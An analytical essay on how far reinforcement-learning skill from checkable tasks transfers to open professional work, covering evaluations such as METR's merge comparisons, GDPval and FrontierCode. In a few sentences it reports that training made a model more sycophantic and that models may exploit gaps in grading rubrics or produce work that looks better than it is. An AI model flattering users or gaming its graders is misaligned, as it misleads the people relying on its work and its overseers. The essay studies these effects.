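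*From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the token rewards, added up over an attempt, equal the pointwise mutual information between the attempt and the feedback. This is the logarithm of how much more likely the attempt becomes once the feedback is known. Some of this total may reflect general habits, such as phrases that become more likely after any feedback, so Shen and colleagues subtract a baseline calculated from other examples to isolate what is specific to the task. Their version had the best overall results in tests of programming, scientific reasoning and tool use.

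This quantity does not measure whether the feedback is right. If the model wrongly concludes from one remark that a client does not care about prices, self-distillation can train that mistake into its parameters, where it is harder to find and correct than in a written note. The method extracts more from each experience if the model can already draw the right conclusions from what it reads, but it does not restore a clear reward or a repeatable environment.

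### The case for learning from experience

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that human data alone cannot take agents beyond what people already know, so they expect agents to learn mainly from long streams of interaction with the world. Rewards would come from an action's measurable consequences instead of a person's advance judgement of it. For example, an agent that helps someone get fitter could use heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The user's feedback would determine how the agent combines these signals, so the reward could change if it led to unwanted results.

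For a supply contract, late deliveries, price increases and complaints would provide such signals long before a court ruling. They would make the reward more frequent and tie it to real events, but each measures only part of what the client wants, and they would not make the environment any more repeatable. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that learning from the physical world takes time, and that a new drug still has to go through real trials even if AI helped to design it.

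## How far skill from checkable tasks carries into open work

Because real results can take years, developers do much of their reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check immediately. They are betting that a model trained on enough of these tasks will also get better at work that nobody can check quickly.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), whose company Mechanize builds training environments, made the case for this bet in *The Upcoming GPT-3 Moment for RL*. Developers usually had to train earlier language models separately for each task. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, could do many tasks after seeing a few examples because it had learned from a very large and varied collection of text. Barnett and colleagues expect a similar change once reinforcement learning covers thousands of varied environments.

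Dwarkesh Patel objected to this kind of argument in a December 2025 essay, *Thoughts on AI progress*. AI companies were paying for environments that taught their models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. A capable office worker doesn't need to rehearse every program in advance, so Patel took the purchases as a sign that the models generalise poorly. The purchases are weak evidence either way, because a company trains a model once for all its users, and teaching it a common program beforehand may be efficient even if it could learn on the job.

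### Why a new task is partly hidden

There is also a theoretical reason for doubt, which *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) illustrates with a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. The robot can look through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map that always marks the right enclosure. It learns to read every map correctly in the training zoos, so it relies on maps. If it then misreads 20% of new maps, it does 15 percentage points worse than if it had looked through the windows.

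The map shows everything the robot needs, so the task is an ordinary MDP. What the robot lacks is certainty about how to read a new map. Ghosh and colleagues describe this situation as an epistemic POMDP, meaning one in which the hidden part is a gap in the agent's knowledge:

1. After training, several environments M are consistent with the agent's experience D. Each has a probability P(M | D).
2. At the start of an episode, chance selects one of these environments, which then stays the same until the end.
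3. The hidden state is the pair (M, s). The agent sees s, the situation it is in, but not M, the rules that apply there.

They proved that, if the agent's initial assumptions about possible environments are right, a policy's expected return on the new task is its return in this POMDP:

J_new(π) = Σ P(M | D) × J_M(π)

The best policy usually needs a memory, because the result of each action is a clue about M.

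Their main example is a guessing game with pictures of clothing. The agent sees a picture and chooses one of ten labels. A right guess ends the game with a reward of 0, while a wrong guess gives −1 and the agent has to guess again for the same picture, up to 20 times. They trained an agent on 10,000 pictures with DQN, the algorithm known from Atari games.

On a new picture, the agent either guessed right at once or repeated the same wrong label until time ran out. Changing the answer never helps in the training MDP, because the picture determines the label and a well-trained agent always gives the correct one.

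Suppose that, given its training, the agent should assign a new picture a 60% chance of being a shirt, 30% a coat and 10% a dress. The average rewards of four strategies are then as follows.

| Strategy | Average reward on the new picture |
|---|---|
| Always guess "shirt" | −8.0 |
| Guess "shirt" first, then choose among all ten labels at random | −3.5 |
| Choose at random each time, with probabilities proportional to √0.6, √0.3 and √0.1 | −1.7 |
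| Guess "shirt", then "coat", then "dress" | −0.5 |

The last strategy is the best possible. The third is the best for an agent that can't remember its earlier guesses, and its square roots make the agent try less likely labels more often than it would if it guessed in proportion to their probabilities. On pictures the agent already knows, all four strategies earn 0, so the reward, though clear, gives the agent no reason to learn the strategy that would help it most when it is unsure.

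The paper also shows that a policy can be best in 99% of possible environments and still be a bad choice. If approving an unfamiliar clause earns a reward of 1 in 99% of environments and loses 200 in the rest, approving it loses about 1 on average. The best action may also be one that a fully informed agent would never take. Suppose one risky action gains 1 in environment A and loses 2 in environment B, while another does the reverse. If A and B are equally likely, each risky action loses 0.5 on average, so an agent that doesn't know which it is in should prefer a safe action worth 0, even though one of the risky actions would be better in each environment.

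Ghosh and colleagues also proposed a remedy. They trained four policies on different random samples of the training tasks and penalised each for disagreeing with a combined policy, which gives weight to any action that at least one of the four favours. They tested this on four video games with 200 training levels each. On new levels, the combined policy clearly beat a standard algorithm in three games and matched it in the fourth. When they reduced one game, a maze, to 50 training levels, the standard algorithm ended up worse on new mazes than the random policy it had started from, a decline the combined policy avoided.

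Language models differ from these agents in ways that favour the bet. They can remember a failed guess because it stays in their context. Lambert also estimates that current training uses around a million environments, far more than the 200 game levels. A model that meets each task only a few times remains unsure during training, so it can earn rewards by checking its work or trying another approach. However, training cannot teach a model to handle kinds of uncertainty that its tasks never include. For example, if every task has an answer that the model can find, training won't teach it when to tell a client that the file doesn't contain enough information to answer the question.

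### From mathematics to other subjects

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 open-weight models with extra training in reasoning to test how far mathematical training carries over to other areas. Most of the models that did well in mathematics had not made similar gains elsewhere.

They then ran a controlled experiment, training versions of Qwen3-14B only on mathematics problems, some by imitating worked solutions and others by reinforcement learning. The models trained by imitation often lost general abilities, while those trained by reinforcement learning also did well in other areas. Imitation changed the models' internal activity and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did. So the training method partly explains the poor transfer in the first comparison, and skill learned by reinforcement learning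 on checkable tasks seems to transfer better than the average of the 20 models suggests.

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected 92,000 checkable tasks in six areas. Models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when trained on other areas. They got much better at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables only when trained on those tasks. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to early training, which includes a great deal of mathematics, code and science. Reinforcement learning in one area may then strengthen knowledge that a model already has in another.

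All six areas have checkable answers, so the study measures transfer between checkable subjects rather than into open work. Training can also have unwanted effects outside the subject it targets. For example, Yang and colleagues found that OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions more often after a stage of RLVR.

If Cheng and colleagues' explanation is right, a contract agent might benefit from practice in other subjects, because legal text is plentiful. But very little public text records what clients privately wanted and how their contracts turned out.

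### Computer-checked mathematics

Mathematics has some of the clearest rewards, and AI has made great progress there. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that an internal OpenAI model solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in September 2026. The model proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, have a fatal flaw, according to the article.

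The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, limits how far the number of primes below a given point can stray from a standard estimate. In August, a member of Anthropic's staff asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt it. The model failed, but according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), it improved a related result. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros of Riemann's zeta function behave as the hypothesis requires, and Claude raised this bound to 67.2%. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a complete proof that he and Claude had found.

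The proof is 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that volunteers confirmed it within about a day. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent programs checked the proof, including two that have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof.

The formal statement is right too. Number theorists and Lean experts had already vetted a version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that version. Few other professions can check such a large piece of work so thoroughly, let alone in a day.

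The proof supports part of the developers' bet, since practice on problems with known answers has evidently helped models with problems that nobody had solved. But the Riemann hypothesis is just as checkable as the practice problems, and a person made some of the decisions that are hardest to score. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search, starting with an easier version of the problem and then moving to one that might allow two ideas to be combined. Claude made an important suggestion near the end of the proof. The proof appeared without an explanatory paper, and although Lean can confirm that every step follows, it can't check whether a reader can understand why.

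A checker also helps after training. If a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, 500 attempts give it a 99.3% chance of at least one success, and Lean can identify any correct proof. A lawyer who gets 500 drafts of a contract, five of them excellent, still has to find those five. The gap between mathematics and law therefore reflects both what the models have learned and how easily people can select good results.

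### Tests and maintainers

A change to a software project can be judged by automated tests or by the project's maintainers, the people responsible for its code, who decide whether to accept it. Researchers can therefore compare a clear but narrow standard, the tests, with a broader one, the maintainers' judgment, using the same task and agent.

In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real software tasks. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of attempts, but none of the changes that METR examined could be merged into the project as they were. They lacked documentation or tests of their own, or the code was poorly written. In a larger comparison, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), METR reported that maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automated tests,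 even after it allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. The agents in that study dated from mid-2024 to late 2025.

Cognition has since built a benchmark, FrontierCode, around the maintainers' standard. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that correct code is now the minimum and that the open question is whether models can write good code. An agent gets a copy of a real project and one problem to fix. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the score combines tests the agent cannot see with a rubric written by maintainers, covering correctness, style, the project's conventions and whether the change breaks anything else.

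Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest part of the benchmark. Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October, and in November *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1% on it, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. The two scores come from different versions, so the difference does not measure progress. But a model that meets the benchmark's standard on about half of a difficult set of tasks has learned much more than how to pass tests.

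METR's comparisons show that a stricter grader can greatly lower a score even when nothing else changes, but not that broader quality is harder to learn. Training that rewards only passing tests does little to encourage an agent to write documentation, even if it could easily learn to. A maintainer's rubric could also serve as a reward, though a model might exploit its gaps as it does with other rubrics. To test this, developers could train one model on tests alone and another on tests plus the rubric, then ask maintainers who did not write the rubric to compare the results.

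### Professional work graded by experts

Three tests of professional work rely on experts' standards. Their first results appeared within about four months of each other, so the available models were similar, but the scores differed widely.

OpenAI's GDPval (September 2025) covers 44 occupations. Experts compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) used complete freelance projects for *Remote Labor Index*, in fields such as architecture, video and game design, and asked whether a reasonable client would accept the result. Mercor's APEX-Agents (January 2026) uses tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. An agent passed only if it met every criterion in the task's rubric.

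| Test | What counted as success | Best result at first publication |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | At least as good as a professional's work | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| APEX-Agents | Every criterion met | 24.0% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| Remote Labor Index | A client would accept the whole project | 2.5% (Manus) |

These systems are old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The comparison is still useful because none of the three tests has a simple answer key. If unclear rewards alone kept models from doing well, all three scores should have been low.

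The tests differ in other ways. GDPval gave the model a full description of the task and the files it needed, while agents in APEX-Agents had to search a company's documents and messages for the relevant facts. GDPval tasks took professionals about seven hours on average, and Remote Labor Index projects took about 29 hours. Many of those projects also required video or 3D design software, which models used poorly at the time.

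GDPval is also good evidence that models can do well at work that is hard to check. In December 2025, three months after the first results, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had equalled or beaten professionals in 70.9% of comparisons. It is unclear whether this came from practice on checkable tasks or from training on similar professional work, because OpenAI does not publish what it trains on. The graders judged only the finished work, and some of it may have looked better than it was, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

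A contract version of GDPval would state the manufacturer's priorities in the brief. It would therefore test drafting but not the work of discovering those priorities, which are part of the hidden state.

### Research tasks at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies have started to measure how well agents do in-house research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures.

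| Research task | Earlier estimate | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | – | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing code that runs models for users | – | 25% (August to October) |

Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, but the drop is smaller than it would be if they were equally likely to fail in every hour of work. In that case, a 46% success rate on three-hour tasks would imply about 21% on six-hour tasks, but the estimate is 35%. This may be because researchers hand over a long task only when they expect the agent to manage it. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise since March does not reflect ability alone.

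The gap of 54 percentage points between the two kinds of work is harder to explain by clear rewards. A program can test whether code that runs models for users produces the right output quickly, but deciding whether a training run has a problem often takes judgement. If clear rewards explained the gap, agents should do better at the code, but they do worse.

The code may need to fit into a large existing system and run efficiently on particular hardware, and the agent may not know all the requirements. Monitoring may consist mostly of recognising familiar warning signs. But unclear rewards could also make the 79% too high. If an agent overlooks a problem and nobody else notices it, the attempt may count as a success. People are more likely to notice when code is broken.

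A small METR team looked for similar trends at Anthropic, spending 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

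The estimate varied from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

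This finding compares well-defined tasks now with well-defined tasks earlier. It does not show that progress on them is faster than on open work, because much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. Progress on open work could be slower, or just as fast but harder to see. The full title of a METR update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, ends with "and are getting harder to measure", which indicates that measurement is becoming a problem even for technical tasks.

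### Other explanations for the gaps

Clear rewards probably explain part of the difference between mathematics and professional work. They let developers train on far more attempts with fewer scoring errors, and they let users pick out the successful attempts afterwards. But fields with clear rewards usually have other advantages. Mathematics and programming have large public collections of worked examples, and developers can copy a codebase or a problem set as often as they like.

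Clear rewards cause some of these advantages. Developers build more environments where results are easy to score, so a field with clear rewards also gets more practice data. Comparing fields with the amount of data held constant would therefore understate the total effect of clear rewards, while simply comparing mathematics with law overstates it.

The effect of missing context is easier to isolate. Developers could give an agent the same draft contract twice, once with the manufacturer's priorities in the brief and once with a simulated client who reveals them only when asked. The same lawyers would grade both results blind, by the same standard. If the agent did well only when the brief included the priorities, the hidden facts would explain the difference, since the grading would be equally clear in both cases. If it did badly both times, asking better questions would not be enough, and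 the developers would have to examine its drafting or the lawyers' standards.
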